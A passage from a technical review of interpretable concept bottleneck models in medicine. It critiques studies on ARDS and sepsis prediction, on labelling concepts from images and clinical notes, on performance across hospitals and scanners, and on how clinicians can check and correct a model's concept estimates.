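The note findings raise a more serious problem, because one of the eight is the language model's overall impression of whether the patient had ARDS, which is the diagnosis itself. In one of the paper's examples, the extended model wrongly diagnosed ARDS, and changing the concept "ARDS" from yes to no corrected the answer, which doesn't test clinical reasoning. Substituting true values for the note findings of misdiagnosed patients raised accuracy from 79% to 94%, but if the "true" value of the ARDS impression is the expert's own diagnosis, the correction gives the model the answer.

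Narain and colleagues argue that the notes should make leakage less likely, because their writers had no part in labelling the patients. But the expert who did the labelling read free-text notes, X-ray reports and heart scans, the same kinds of record that the language model was given. Some of the improvement may therefore measure how closely the model's output matches the expert's reading of the same documents. The basic inputs can leak the diagnosis too. They include six groups of diagnosis codes for supposedly pre-existing lung disease, and one group, J80 to J99, includes the code for ARDS (J80).

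The circularity probably does not explain the whole result. When the researchers added the note findings one at a time, the ARDS impression gave an accuracy of 73% and pneumonia gave 76%, so the impression was not the most useful finding. Using the whole record, including a discharge summary written after the illness, is also reasonable for the study's purpose of labelling old records. But the result can't support the claim that such a model would diagnose ARDS in a patient who is still in intensive care. A fairer test would leave out the ARDS impression, use only notes written before diagnosis, and take its labels from experts who had not seen those notes.

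### Sepsis models in 2026

Future SOFA scores make better concepts than current ones. Kumar, Kannampallil and colleagues, in *Explaining Longitudinal Clinical Outcomes using Domain-Knowledge driven Intermediate Concepts*, predicted organ scores from 87 hourly variables and used them to estimate the risk of death within 24 hours. A forecast such as "the liver will fail tomorrow" gives a doctor information that the present score does not. However, their model also computes each organ's weight from the patient's data, so the data can affect the risk estimate through the weights as well as the scores.

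Three sepsis models from 2026 handle vital signs and blood tests in different ways.

In *Temporal Sepsis Modeling*, Lemaire, Mellouli and Jaquet (2026) used only measured values. Their program generated 1,000 candidate summaries from up to 12 hourly readings, and a simple probabilistic classifier kept 98 of them. The classifier had an AUC of 0.983 in the main comparison, close to the 0.985 of much larger tree-based models, although another table gives 0.971 for a model with the same number of summaries. The 3,940 patients had unusually complete records and about half had sepsis, which makes the task easier than on a real ward.

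Some parts of that model make no sense, although all of them are readable. Its most important summary is the lowest exhaled carbon dioxide during hours when blood calcium was above 8.075. The paper also lists the changes that would turn one patient's prediction from sepsis to no sepsis. They include a drop in the lowest temperature from 37.6 to 31.3 °C, more acidic blood, and a rise in the oxygen share of the inhaled air from 40% to 101%. A share above 100% is impossible, and a real patient whose measurements moved in this direction would be close to death, yet the estimated probability of sepsis drops from 99.98% to 47%. Lemaire and colleagues advise that an expert should decide which inputs may change, but the example still shows that naming the measurements behind a prediction is not enough to justify it clinically.

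In *Clinically Interpretable Sepsis Early Warning via LLM-Guided Simulation of Temporal Physiological Dynamics*, Nie, Qu and colleagues (2026) use a language model to forecast vital signs and other measurements at the hour when sepsis might begin. Their system then corrects implausible values and classifies the patient. The AUC was 0.861 at 24 hours before onset and 0.903 at 4 hours. On records from a second database, which covers many American hospitals, it was 0.852 and 0.901. A conventional network reached 0.845 and 0.900 on the first database, so the advantage was small, especially close to onset.

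The classifier receives the patient's full history as well as the forecasts, so the forecasts are not a bottleneck. Removing the forecasting step lowered the AUC by about 0.04 on average. Removing the written summary of the patient's trends, warning signs and records lowered it to between 0.50 and 0.54, little better than guessing. Plain logistic regression scored between 0.64 and 0.87 without any such text. The forecasts help, but a doctor who reads them sees only a minor part of what drives the warning. Forecasts a day ahead were also rather inaccurate, with mean squared errors of 1.37 for systolic blood pressure and 1.54 for oxygen saturation. If those errors are on a standardised scale, as their size suggests, always forecasting the average would have given an error of about 1.

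In *SepsisLens*, Ou and Li (2026) kept the variables apart for as long as possible. Most networks mix all measurements at an early stage, after which nobody can say which part of the result belongs to lactate. SepsisLens processes each of 31 variables separately, together with its recent trend, the time since its last measurement and whether anyone has measured it at all. Each variable then contributes a positive or negative amount to the risk, and the model adds these amounts up within six organ groups:

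logit = (sum of the six organ contributions) + α × (correction from all variables together)

SepsisLens predicted sepsis within six hours with an AUC of 0.939 on 6,578 test admissions from MIMIC-IV, compared with 0.910 for the best competing model. When Ou and Li set the models to catch at least 90% of sepsis cases, SepsisLens raised alerts in 6.8% of the hours recorded for patients without sepsis, compared with 7.2% for the next best model. A version that mixed the variables early had an AUC of 0.944, so separating them barely reduced accuracy.

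The variables with the largest contributions also affect the output more than random ones do. Ou and Li tested this on correct alerts by making the model treat selected variables as never measured. Hiding the variable with the largest contribution cancelled 59% of alerts, while hiding a random one cancelled 36%. With five variables hidden, the figures were 96% and 84%, so the gap narrowed from 23 to 12 percentage points.

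SepsisLens is still not a strict concept bottleneck model, because the correction term in its formula is a side channel that mixes all the variables. Ou and Li did not test how the model performs without this term. The model's organ groups also do not include one for infection, although the definition of sepsis requires a suspected infection.

Ou and Li used SOFA-based labels to train each organ contribution to reflect failure of that organ. The contributions then identified organ failure with an average AUC of 0.940. When they removed those labels, this AUC fell to 0.567, while the accuracy for sepsis barely changed (0.939 with the labels and 0.940 without). The model still displayed a number for each organ group, but the number for the kidneys, for example, no longer reliably indicated whether the kidneys were failing.

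## How are concepts obtained from medical images and clinical notes?

Labelling concepts in blood tests takes almost no extra work because a published rule can, for example, convert a creatinine result into a kidney score. There is no such rule for identifying an "irregular border" from the pixels of a skin photograph, so a person or a program has to label that finding in the training images.

Labelling images by hand takes specialists a lot of work. *Concept Complement Bottleneck Model for Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wang, Hou and Chen, 2024) used SkinCon, a set of 3,230 skin photographs in which two dermatologists had marked 48 findings such as ulcers and scars. This required about 155,000 yes/no judgements. The researchers kept only the 22 findings that appeared in at least 50 photographs. A shortage of specialist labels also weakened Irfan and colleagues' knee X-ray model.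 Its agreement with the specialists on bone spurs at one site fell from 0.67 on validation images to 0.10 on test images.

Irfan and colleagues also lacked the resources to measure how well their two specialists agreed. Experts often disagree about findings. If two radiologists cannot agree on whether a margin is blurred, the model has no single right answer to learn, and a low score against one radiologist's labels may reflect their disagreement more than a bad model.

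Researchers get concepts from four main sources: experts who rate each image, checklists that specialists already use in their reports, AI models that score named findings, and patterns that a network learns by itself and people name later. The first two overlap because a checklist supplies the names and definitions, but someone still has to rate the images.

### Radiologists' ratings of lung nodules

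A lung nodule is a small spot on a CT scan that may be cancer. *Dual-Scale Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Network for Explainable 3D Lung Nodule Malignancy Classification* (Ali, Iftikhar and colleagues, 2026) uses LIDC-IDRI, a public collection in which several radiologists independently described each nodule. Six of the eight concepts are ratings from 1 to 5, including how round the nodule is and how far spikes radiate from its edge (spiculation). The other two, calcification and internal structure, are categories.

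Ali and colleagues kept the radiologists' disagreement in the training labels. Suppose three radiologists rate one nodule's spiculation 2, 4 and 5, and another's 3, 4 and 4. Both sets of ratings average 3.67, although the radiologists nearly agree on the second nodule. The team recorded the share of radiologists who gave a rating above 1, above 2, above 3 and above 4, instead of the average. These shares are 1, 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 for the first nodule and 1, 1, 2/3 and 0 for the second. The model learns to predict the four shares, and its estimate of the rating is 1 plus their sum. This gives 3.67 for both nodules, so the disagreement affects training but is not reflected in the number passed to the final stage.

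To classify a nodule, the model takes two cubes from the scan, one 64 mm wide for the nodule's shape and one 96 mm wide for its surroundings. It condenses them into 256 numbers and estimates the eight concepts from those. On 158 test nodules, agreement with the radiologists, where 0 is chance, was highest for subtlety (how easily the nodule stands out) at 0.57 and spiculation at 0.52, and lowest for texture at 0.23 and roundness at 0.19. The estimates were within one point of the radiologists' rating for 84% to 94% of nodules, but this is a lenient test on a five-point scale. Accuracy for calcification was 90% overall but averaged only 45% across its classes, because some classes are much more common than others. Every test nodule had the same internal structure, so the 100% accuracy on that concept doesn't show that the model can tell different structures apart.

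The model separated malignant from benign nodules with an AUC of 0.944. These labels were based on radiologists' average suspicion ratings, not biopsies. Nodules rated at least 4 out of 5 counted as malignant, and those rated at most 2 counted as benign. The test excluded the 1,558 nodules in between, 58% of the total. The same radiologists also rated the concepts from the same scans, which probably makes the malignancy label easier to predict from the concepts.

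The final stage adds a score based on the concepts to a score based directly on the 256 image features, which are a side channel. The concepts had almost no influence. When the researchers replaced them with the radiologists' own ratings, none of the 158 diagnoses changed. The researchers had also trained a version that used only the concepts. Its AUC on validation data was 0.944, compared with 0.952 for the full model. With both set to catch 92% of malignant nodules, the concept-only version correctly cleared 81% of benign ones, and the full model cleared 89%. That is a substantial drop, though it comes from a single training run and 162 nodules, and some hospitals might accept more false alarms in exchange for a diagnosis that depends on the ratings.

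### Checklists that specialists already use

Dermatologists have a seven-point checklist for melanoma, with items such as irregular streaks and a blue-whitish veil. Breast radiologists describe lumps using terms from the BI-RADS reporting standard. These lists make good concept sets because clinicians know the terms and chose them for their relevance to the diagnosis.

*Concept-induced Graph Perception Model for Interpretable Diagnosis* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that converts the name of each finding into a list of numbers and uses it to locate the parts of the image relevant to that finding. The model estimates the findings from those parts, models how they relate to one another, and computes the diagnosis from a weight for each finding. On Derm7pt, a set of skin images labelled with the seven-point checklist, the AUC was 0.866 for the findings and 0.885 for telling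 melanoma from a harmless mole. On breast ultrasound, with seven BI-RADS findings, the AUC was 0.795 for the findings and 0.891 for the diagnosis.

A plain concept bottleneck model did much worse in the same comparison, with an AUC of 0.711 for the skin findings and 0.542 for the breast findings. But Wang and colleagues trained a plain model on the same two datasets and got AUCs of 0.822 and 0.708. The two groups may have divided the images differently, but a gap of 0.11 to 0.17 between two versions of the same baseline is large enough to account for much of the improvement credited to either group's new design.

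A label such as "irregular streaks: yes" applies to the whole image, so a model can learn to predict it from the wrong part. *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) ties each concept to a region that the user can inspect, and reports diagnostic performance similar to that of standard models on medical images.

### Letting a vision-language model score the findings

Instead of paying experts, researchers can use a model that has already learned from many captioned images. In a common type, one network turns an image into a list of numbers, and another turns a phrase into a list of the same length. Training brings the lists closer when the phrase describes the image, so the similarity between the lists for a new photograph and the phrase "irregular border" can serve as a score for that finding.

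Patrício, Teixeira and Neves (2025), in *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust*, built a skin-lesion system without training any models themselves. In the first step, a vision-language model for dermatology scores phrases describing seven criteria: colour, shape, border, skin pattern, texture, symmetry and elevation. The system writes the phrases that score above a threshold into a question. In the second step, a language model answers the question with "nevus" (a mole) or "melanoma". A doctor can correct a finding by editing the text, and adding a finding requires no retraining.

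The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of melanomas found and the share of moles correctly cleared.

| Dataset | Plain concept bottleneck | Two-step system | Melanomas found by the two-step system |
|---|---|---|---|
| PH2 | 70.1% | 85.1% | 79% |
| Derm7pt | 77.6% | 79.8% | 67% |
| HAM10000 | 70.8% | 75.0% | 76% |

The two-step system's advantage is probably smaller than it looks. On Derm7pt, the plain model found 69.3% of melanomas and correctly cleared 89.5% of moles. These average 79.4%, but the paper reports 77.6%. With averages calculated this way, the two systems are practically level on Derm7pt, and the gap on HAM10000 shrinks from 4.2 to 2.5 points. The two-step system also missed a third of the melanomas in Derm7pt, which would be unacceptable in a clinic.

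Patrício and colleagues do not report how accurate the seven criteria were, but they tested a different vision-language model, MONET, by replacing its findings with the dataset's expert labels. Balanced accuracy on Derm7pt rose from 60.5% to 81.1% with one language model and from 67.9% to 72.6% with another, which suggests many of MONET's findings were wrong or unhelpful.

The second step also has problems, as its results can depend heavily on which language model is used. With findings from another dermatology model, one language model detected 6% of the melanomas in PH2 and correctly cleared 96% of the moles. Another, given findings from the same source, detected 87% of the melanomas but cleared fewer than 1% of the moles. Language models also lack the readable weights of a linear label predictor, so nobody can look up how they weigh "asymmetrical" against "smooth".

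The best results on PH2 and Derm7pt also relied on worked examples in the question. The system finds the training images most similar to the new one and adds their findings and diagnoses to the question. On PH2, a single example raised balanced accuracy from 78.1% to 85.1%. But the system uses the raw image to choose examples, so the diagnosis of a similar lesion can reach the language model through a side channel that bypasses the findings, even though everything in the question is readable text.

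A vision-language model can also label the training images for an ordinary concept bottleneck model. Zhao and colleagues tried this on skin photographs and tested the diagnoses on the original test data. The ordinary model's AUC was 0.725 with the dermatologists' concept labels and 0.726 with machine-made ones. The researchers present this as a test of robustness, and it suggests that machine-made labels need not make the diagnoses less accurate. They did not report concept accuracy for this experiment, so it is unclear whether the concepts were still right.

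### Learning new concepts from the data

A fixed list of findings may omit something that helps with the diagnosis, so Wang and colleagues added a few extra concepts that have no names or labels. Each listed finding has its own small network layer, which extracts the relevant features from the image and compares them with the finding's name. The model learns the extra concepts only through training to improve the diagnosis, with a penalty that keeps their internal representations different from those of the listed findings and from one another.

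| Dataset | Known concepts | Added concepts | Diagnosis AUC without added concepts | Diagnosis AUC with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derm7pt (skin) | 7 | 2 | 0.909 | 0.940 |
| SkinCon (skin) | 22 | 3 | 0.832 | 0.846 |
| BrEaST (breast ultrasound) | 7 | 2 | 0.878 | 0.885 |
| LIDC-IDRI (lung CT) | 8 | 2 | 0.902 | 0.905 |

Only the increase on Derm7pt is clearly larger than the variation between test runs. The extended model did slightly better there than a standard network with no readable concepts, which reached 0.920. The AUC for the seven known findings rose only slightly, from 0.834 to 0.839.

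The paper calls the added concepts "C1" and "C2" and leaves their clinical meaning to future work. Wang and colleagues added as many concepts as there are diagnoses, reasoning that the model needs at least one feature per diagnosis. It is therefore quite possible that C1 is just the network's prediction of melanoma, in which case knowing that C1 tipped the diagnosis would tell a dermatologist very little. The penalty would not prevent this, since it only keeps the new concepts distinct from the known ones.

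Other methods name the discovered concepts automatically. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), a program merges names with nearly identical meanings, and a model then marks whether each concept is present in the images of a 25-picture grid. This produces about 1,000 labelled examples per concept without human annotators. *AnyBottle* (2026) also uses an automated agent to name its concepts, and its tests include skin images. It trains the bottleneck to imitate an existing opaque model, so the bottleneck can repeat that model's mistakes even when the concept names look sensible. The paper recommends that people review the names before anyone uses such a model for important decisions.

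### ShifaMind and the codes in discharge summaries

Clinical notes already contain findings in words, which should make labelling easier. Narain and colleagues had a language model extract eight findings from notes for their ARDS study. Sved and Lu (2026) used a simpler method on a much larger scale in *SHIFAMIND*. Their system, ShifaMind, reads a hospital discharge summary and assigns codes from ICD-10, the international classification of diseases. They trained and tested it on 113,918 admissions from MIMIC-IV, using 50 common codes.

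The concepts are 160 words and abbreviations, such as "fever", "hypotension" and "dialysis". A rule-based program marks a concept as present if the word occurs in the note, unless a nearby phrase negates it, as in "denies fever". In a sample of 5,000 notes, the negation rule removed 10.8% of the matches. No clinician checked the labels. Some of the words, including "chest", "bowel" and "elevated", are not findings.

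ShifaMind first condenses the whole note into a summary, p_t, a list of 768 numbers. From there, the concepts on display and the diagnosis follow different routes:

displayed concepts = σ(W_c p_t + b_c)

diagnosis logits = W_d · LayerNorm(g ⊙ p_c) + b_d

In the first line, σ is the formula that converts a logit into a probability, and W_c and b_c are learned settings. The second line uses another list of 768 numbers, p_c. The model produces this list by using 160 search patterns, one for each concept name, to collect information from the note, then averaging the results. The gate g multiplies each number in p_c by a value between 0 and 1 that depends on p_c and the summary of the note. The model then rescales the result (LayerNorm) and computes a logit for each code.

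ShifaMind does not use the displayed concepts to predict the diagnosis code, and in this respect it resembles a multi-task network. Suppose a hospital coder sees "hypotension: 0.9" next to a code for kidney failure and knows that the patient's blood pressure was normal. She can change the 0.9 to 0, but the code will stay the same. Checking the displayed concepts against the note therefore tests only the part of the model that produces them, and all 160 could be right even when the code is wrong.

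The diagnosis uses the search patterns, but they are never trained directly on the concept labels, and averaging mixes all 160 together. Sved and Lu acknowledge that they have not validated the patterns as detectors of the named concepts. Removing the patterns lowered macro-F1, the main accuracy measure, only from 0.712 to 0.689. Macro-F1 combines the share of true codes found with the share of assigned codes that are correct, and averages the result over the 50 codes.

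ShifaMind matched the best earlier system, which scored 0.711. A strict concept bottleneck model scored 0.164. The paper attributes that low score to the narrowness of the bottleneck, but I am wary of that explanation.

 

The strict model averaged only 0.042 on the 18 rarest codes. Those codes include gout, palliative care and a low platelet count, which all have matching terms on the concept list ("gout", "palliative" and "thrombocytopenia"). A working bottleneck should find such codes easily, so poor training is the more likely problem.

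Sved and Lu also report that ShifaMind's explanations score better than the strict model's, but the difference comes almost entirely from ShifaMind finding more of the true codes. In 70% of cases where a code applied, ShifaMind assigned it and displayed at least one correct related concept, compared with 15% for the strict model. ShifaMind found 76% of the true codes and the strict model found 16%. Among the codes that each model found, the share with a correct related concept was therefore about the same, just over 90%.

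The systems differ greatly in how well anyone has checked their concepts:

| System | Source of the concept labels | Concepts | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues (lung CT) | Several radiologists per nodule | 8 | 0.19 to 0.57 for the six ratings |
| Zhao and colleagues (Derm7pt) | Seven-point checklist | 7 | AUC 0.866 |
| Wang and colleagues (Derm7pt) | Checklist, plus learned concepts | 7 + 2 | AUC 0.839 for the seven, none for the two |
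| Patrício and colleagues (skin) | Vision-language model | 7 | Not reported |
| Sved and Lu (notes) | Word search with negation rules | 160 | Not reported |

Automatic labelling saves the cost of annotation, but measuring concept accuracy still requires some expert labels. A few hundred cases would be enough for a first check, and Sved and Lu describe a smaller expert-labelled set as an important next step.

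### Images from other scanners and hospitals

All the agreement figures in the table come from the same datasets that the researchers used for training. Ali and colleagues also tested their lung model, unchanged, on 536 nodules from a separate dataset, LNDb. Its AUC fell from 0.944 to 0.787, and the share of malignant nodules it detected fell from 87% to 64%. They report only the malignancy results for LNDb, so it is unknown whether the estimates of spiculation or roundness also got worse.

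In *Integrating Clinical Knowledge into Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pang, Ke and colleagues (2024) trained models to identify five types of white blood cell from 11 concepts, such as the shape of the nucleus and the colour of the granules. The F1 score was above 99% on images from the original source. On two collections with different stains and imaging devices, it fell to 66–76% on one and 40–54% on the other, depending on the network. Pang and colleagues do not report concept accuracy on the new images. But the models identify cells from the predicted concepts alone, and the cell types are the same in every laboratory, so most of the drop probably came from errors in predicting the concepts.

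An older system shows one advantage of having two stages when this happens. In 2018, two years before concept bottleneck models got their name, De Fauw and colleagues described it in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*. The system read optical coherence tomography scans, which are cross-sectional images of the eye built from reflected light (*The Classification of Common Macular Diseases Using Deep Learning*, 2023). A first network turned each scan into a map of tissues and abnormalities, such as fluid under the retina. A second network received only the map and recommended how urgently the patient should see a specialist. A concept bottleneck model also bases its prediction only on the first stage's output, but that output is a list of named findings rather than a picture.

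The referrals became much less accurate on scans from a different type of machine. De Fauw and colleagues retrained the first network with hand-marked scans from the new machine and left the second unchanged, and accuracy recovered. A hospital with a new scanner would therefore need to have the tissues in some of its scans marked by hand, but it would not have to retrain the network that recommends urgent referrals from the tissue maps.

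### Does it help to teach the model which findings matter?

Pang and colleagues tried to make their models more robust by adding a pathologist's knowledge. The pathologist looked at 50 images, ten of each cell type, and rated each concept's importance for that type as high, medium or low. For eosinophils, which have red granules, she rated granule colour high and cell shape low.

During training, the method removes one concept at a time and measures how much the probability of the cell type changes:

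Δ = |probability with all concepts − probability without this concept|

It then adds a penalty of 1 − Δ for each high-ranking concept and Δ for each low-ranking one. Suppose the model gives a 90% probability of an eosinophil, which drops to 50% without granule colour and to 89% without cell shape. The penalties are 0.6 and 0.01, so training pushes the model to depend even more on granule colour. The penalty for a high-ranking concept disappears only if removing that concept changes the probability completely, and such a model could also make a wrong prediction because of a single wrong concept. The paper does not discuss this risk.

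The ranking helped a little. Across six versions of the model, the F1 score rose by 1 to 4 points on one of the new blood-cell collections and by 1 to 8 points on the other. The 95% confidence intervals overlapped in all twelve comparisons, but the score rose every time. It also rose by 1 to 4 points for all six versions on a set of skin photographs. In one version, Pang and colleagues replaced the pathologist's ranking with a random one, and the score changed from 66.3% to 67.4% on the first blood-cell collection and from 54.5% to 52.7% on the second. With the real ranking it rose to 70.5% and 58.4%, so the content of the ranking probably matters. Even with the ranking, the models scored far below the 99% they had reached on familiar images.

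The benefit may not carry over to other tasks. Zhao and colleagues included a model called ICK-CBM, apparently the same method, in their comparison. It was slightly more accurate than a plain concept bottleneck model on both sets of skin images (84.7% against 82.2% and 79.5% against 78.1%), but much less accurate on breast ultrasound (51.0% against 74.9%). The ultrasound set has only 254 images, and they do not explain the drop.

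## What can a clinician check and correct at each stage?

A doctor treating a patient can only check what the model displays and overrule what is wrong, since better labels and retraining help only future patients. She can check the input data, then the concept estimates, the label predictor's weights and the final probability. Checking the concepts alone is not enough because the label predictor can be wrong even when it receives correct concepts, as *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) points out.

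### The input data

The invented sepsis patient's inputs include a mean arterial pressure of 62 mmHg, a lactate of 3.8 mmol/L and a creatinine of 2.1 mg/dL. A clinician can compare them with the chart to catch a typing error, another patient's result or a wrong unit. Many hospitals report creatinine in µmol/L, where 2.1 mg/dL is about 186. If nobody converted the number, the model would receive a value almost 90 times too high.

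Old values are harder to spot because the number looks plausible. The lactate of 3.8 may come from a sample taken five hours ago, before she received fluids. If the laboratory never measured lactate, the number may be a typical value that the program filled in. The doctor can catch this only if the screen shows when each value was measured and marks those the program carried forward or filled in.

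It is better to fix a wrong input than to edit the concepts that depend on it, because the whole model then runs again with the right value. A corrected lactate value, for example, can change both "circulatory failure" and "infection".

Checking the inputs cannot reveal information that the model never received. If the model has no access to blood culture results, every input on the screen can be correct while the infection estimate stays at 0.3, even after a positive culture.

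### The concept estimates

The clinician next compares each estimate with the chart or the image. She can check "kidney dysfunction: 0.8" against the creatinine and urine output, and a radiologist can look for a bone spur on the film. This check works best when the clinician has evidence the model lacked, such as a culture result. If the film is blurred, the radiologist and the model may both miss the spur.

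Clinicians can catch only large errors this way. A positive culture is a good reason to reject an infection estimate of 0.3, but a clinician can't tell from the chart whether kidney dysfunction should be 0.8 or 0.7. An estimate can also be right for a bad reason. A model might rate infection as likely only because a colleague has already ordered antibiotics, and the clinician couldn't see this from a single patient's screen.

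### The weights

The weights are the same for every patient, so a hospital can check them once for each version of the model. In the invented model, all three are positive, as they should be, since each finding makes sepsis more likely. A clinician can judge the size of each weight by its effect on the odds, which are the probability of sepsis divided by the probability of no sepsis. Raising a concept from 0 to 1 multiplies the odds by e to the power of its weight. That multiplier is 2.7 for kidney dysfunction, 4.5 for circulatory failure and 20 for infection.

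The model has a fault even though each of those numbers looks reasonable on its own. For a patient whose circulation and kidneys have certainly failed and who certainly has no infection, the logit is 1.5 + 1.0 + 0 − 3.5 = −1.0, which gives a 27% probability of sepsis. Sepsis requires an infection by definition, so the probability should be close to zero. A weighted sum cannot make organ failure count only when there is an infection. Trying the model on a few extreme cases exposes this kind of fault more reliably than reading the weights.

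A concept's weight can have an unexpected sign and still be correct. When two concepts overlap, like the worst and the average lung score in Narain and colleagues' ARDS model, each weight reflects what that concept adds once the other is known. One weight can be negative even though both scores rise as the lungs get worse. A weight's size also depends on the concept's scale, because a grade from 0 to 4 needs a smaller weight than a probability to have the same effect over its full range. Some label predictors, such as Koh and colleagues' three-layer knee network, have no single weight for each concept, so a radiologist would have to change one finding at a time and see how the grade changes.

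### The final probability

The doctor can redo the addition to check that the concepts and weights produce 0.39. She can also compare the result with her own judgement. If the inputs, concepts and weights all look right but 0.39 seems far too low, the model probably lacks a relevant concept. For example, she may know that the patient takes drugs that suppress the immune system, which none of the three concepts covers.

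Checking whether a predicted sepsis probability of 0.39 is accurate takes many patients, because any one patient either has sepsis or does not. If the prediction is accurate, about 39 of every 100 patients with a predicted probability near 0.39 should have sepsis.

### How a correction works

A clinician corrects a concept by replacing its estimate. The label predictor then recalculates the diagnosis using the new value and the existing estimates for the other concepts, without rerunning the concept predictor. When the invented patient's blood culture comes back positive, the doctor changes "infection" from 0.3 to 1. The contribution of "infection" rises from 0.90 to 3.00, which raises the logit from −0.45 to 1.65 and the probability of sepsis from 0.39 to 0.84.

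The correction applies only to this patient, and the concept predictor stays the same, so it will probably underestimate infection again in the next similar patient. The clinician also can't use the new probability to predict what treatment would do. Koh and colleagues stress that a correction changes the model's estimate of a finding, not the finding itself. Setting "circulatory failure" to 0 would lower the patient's probability of sepsis from 0.39 to 0.14, but a drug that raises her blood pressure would not cure an infection.

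Corrections become awkward when the label predictor takes logits as input instead of probabilities. The logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 4.6 for 0.99, 6.9 for 0.999 and infinite for 1. A clinician's "yes" therefore has no finite logit, and the program has to substitute a large number. If the weight on this logit were 1, using 6.9 instead of 4.6 would add 2.3 to the final logit, although the clinician said the same thing in both cases.

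In their bird model, Koh and colleagues set a corrected concept's logit to the 95th percentile of its training values for "yes" and the 5th percentile for "no". Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024) note in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* that this can move the logit in the wrong direction. If the 95th percentile is 3.0 and the model has already given infection a logit of 3.5, a doctor who confirms the infection would lower the logit to 3.0. Their method moves the logit only in the direction of the clinician's answer and limits the size of the move according to how uncertain the model was.

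The version of the bird model that takes probabilities as input avoids this problem. It was less accurate before correction but improved more when corrected. That could be a reasonable trade for a clinical tool that doctors will correct often.

### The 2020 knee experiment

Koh and colleagues tested corrections on the knee X-rays by replacing estimated findings with the values recorded in the dataset. They chose the order of replacement on separate validation data and used the same order for every knee. Replacing the first two findings cut the typical error in the severity grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

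A program, rather than a radiologist, made the corrections. It took each value from the reference labels, so there was no hesitation and, by that standard, no error. Those findings also define the arthritis grade, so supplying two true values gives part of the answer. A radiologist who has just graded the findings herself has already done part of the model's work. Koh and colleagues thought a radiologist and the model together might outperform either alone, but said that showing this would take careful human studies.

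The effect of corrections depended on how the model was trained. The independent model, whose second stage had learned from true findings, had slightly higher error than the other two types without corrections, but the lowest error once the program had replaced all ten findings. In a joint model trained with much more weight on the grade than on the findings (λ = 0.01), corrections slightly increased the error. Its values for "bone spur" and the other findings did not match the true findings well, so the true values did not fit what its second stage had learned.

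Koh and colleagues found that corrections helped less when they replaced the three-layer label predictor with a simpler weighted sum, although accuracy before correction was similar. They could not explain why. This is a drawback for clinical use, because the weighted sum is the version whose weights a doctor can check.

### Why one edit should move other concepts

In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, correcting one finding does not change the model's estimates of the others. If a radiologist marks a lung as collapsed, the estimates for related findings stay the same, even if they were uncertain for the same reason. She then has to correct each of them by hand.

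Vandenhirtz and colleagues' model also learns how the errors in its concept estimates go together. It represents the concept logits with a multivariate normal distribution, which has an average for each concept and a covariance for each pair. After a correction to concept k, every other concept j moves as follows:

new logit of j = old logit of j + (covariance of j and k / variance of k) × (change in logit of k)

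Suppose the ratio for kidney dysfunction and infection is 0.3, and the program represents the doctor's "yes" for infection as a probability of 0.95. The infection logit rises by 3.8, so the kidney logit rises by about 1.1 and the kidney estimate rises from 0.80 to 0.93. The probability of sepsis becomes 0.86 instead of 0.84.

Correcting a culture result to positive probably should not change the kidney estimate, because that estimate comes largely from a measured creatinine, which the culture result does not alter. Passing on a correction is more useful when the related findings are still uncertain. Vandenhirtz and colleagues offer one version of their model that uses the same covariances for everyone and another that estimates them for each case. They recommend the second by default, and it seems safer in medicine because it can learn not to change well-measured concepts.

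On artificial data and two sets of everyday photographs, their model improved faster than the alternatives over the first few corrections. An older method, which predicts each concept from the ones before it, also updates later concepts after a correction, but it took about 15 times as long to make predictions. *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) instead scores whole combinations of data, concepts and diagnosis, then uses the corrected concepts to work out the remaining ones and the diagnosis.

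A hospital may be able to improve how its concept bottleneck model responds to corrections without replacing the model. In *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025) added a small covariance module to a trained model that identifies birds and left the rest unchanged. Training the module took 12 minutes, compared with two hours for the original model. Average accuracy over the series of corrections rose from 0.955 to 0.968. Switching the module off restores the original predictions exactly, which Hoffmann and colleagues consider valuable for medical models that have already been approved. With the module on, predictions made after a correction would still differ from those the hospital had tested.

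None of these three groups' results on linked corrections comes from patient data. In the ARDS study, which did use patient data, adjusting correlated concepts also fixed at least as many errors as changing three concepts alone.

### When a true correction makes the diagnosis worse

Errors in two concepts can partly cancel each other out, so correcting only one can make the diagnosis less accurate. Suppose the invented patient does have sepsis, but her blood pressure is low because of a sedative, so the estimate of 0.9 for "circulatory failure" is also wrong. The doctor notices this error first and sets the concept to 0. The probability of sepsis falls from 0.39 to 0.14, further from the truth, even though the correction was right. It rises to 0.57 only when the doctor also sets "infection" to 1.

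In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) measured how often correcting only some concepts increases the average loss across many images. They trained models on bird images, with 50 concepts and a side channel, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Although the models had been trained to do well once every concept was correct, the average loss rose above its uncorrected level at some point in 91.2% of the orders. Adding a penalty for corrections that increase the loss reduced this to 51.4%.

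The side channel helps to explain the problem. The label predictor learns to combine the estimated concepts, including their typical errors, with the information in the side channel. Correcting a concept leaves the side channel unchanged, which produces a combination the predictor has rarely seen. However, the 91.2% overstates the problem because it counts even minute increases. The largest increase across each model's 512 orders averaged only 0.0054 for the models without the penalty and 0.0004 for those with it.

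Corrections can also do less harm simply because the model responds less to all of them. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested this on breast ultrasound in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, using findings marked by two experienced readers, with a senior colleague settling disagreements. They measured harm (the average increase in loss from corrections that made the prediction worse) separately from useful gain (the average decrease in loss from corrections that improved it).

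Lai and colleagues compared a model trained on the average effect of possible corrections with one trained on the worst effect. They gave both the same starting prediction so that only their responses to corrections differed. On the largest public dataset, training on the worst effect reduced harm by 0.039 but reduced useful gain by 0.073, so the corrected predictions were worse overall. The same pattern appeared in all 21 comparisons, but these shared data and models, so they are not independent confirmations.

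The models in this study estimated the findings poorly. On that dataset, always guessing the most common value would have been more accurate for every finding. Better concept predictors might change the result. On another 146 cases that the researchers had held back, the difference was in the same direction but small enough to be due to chance.

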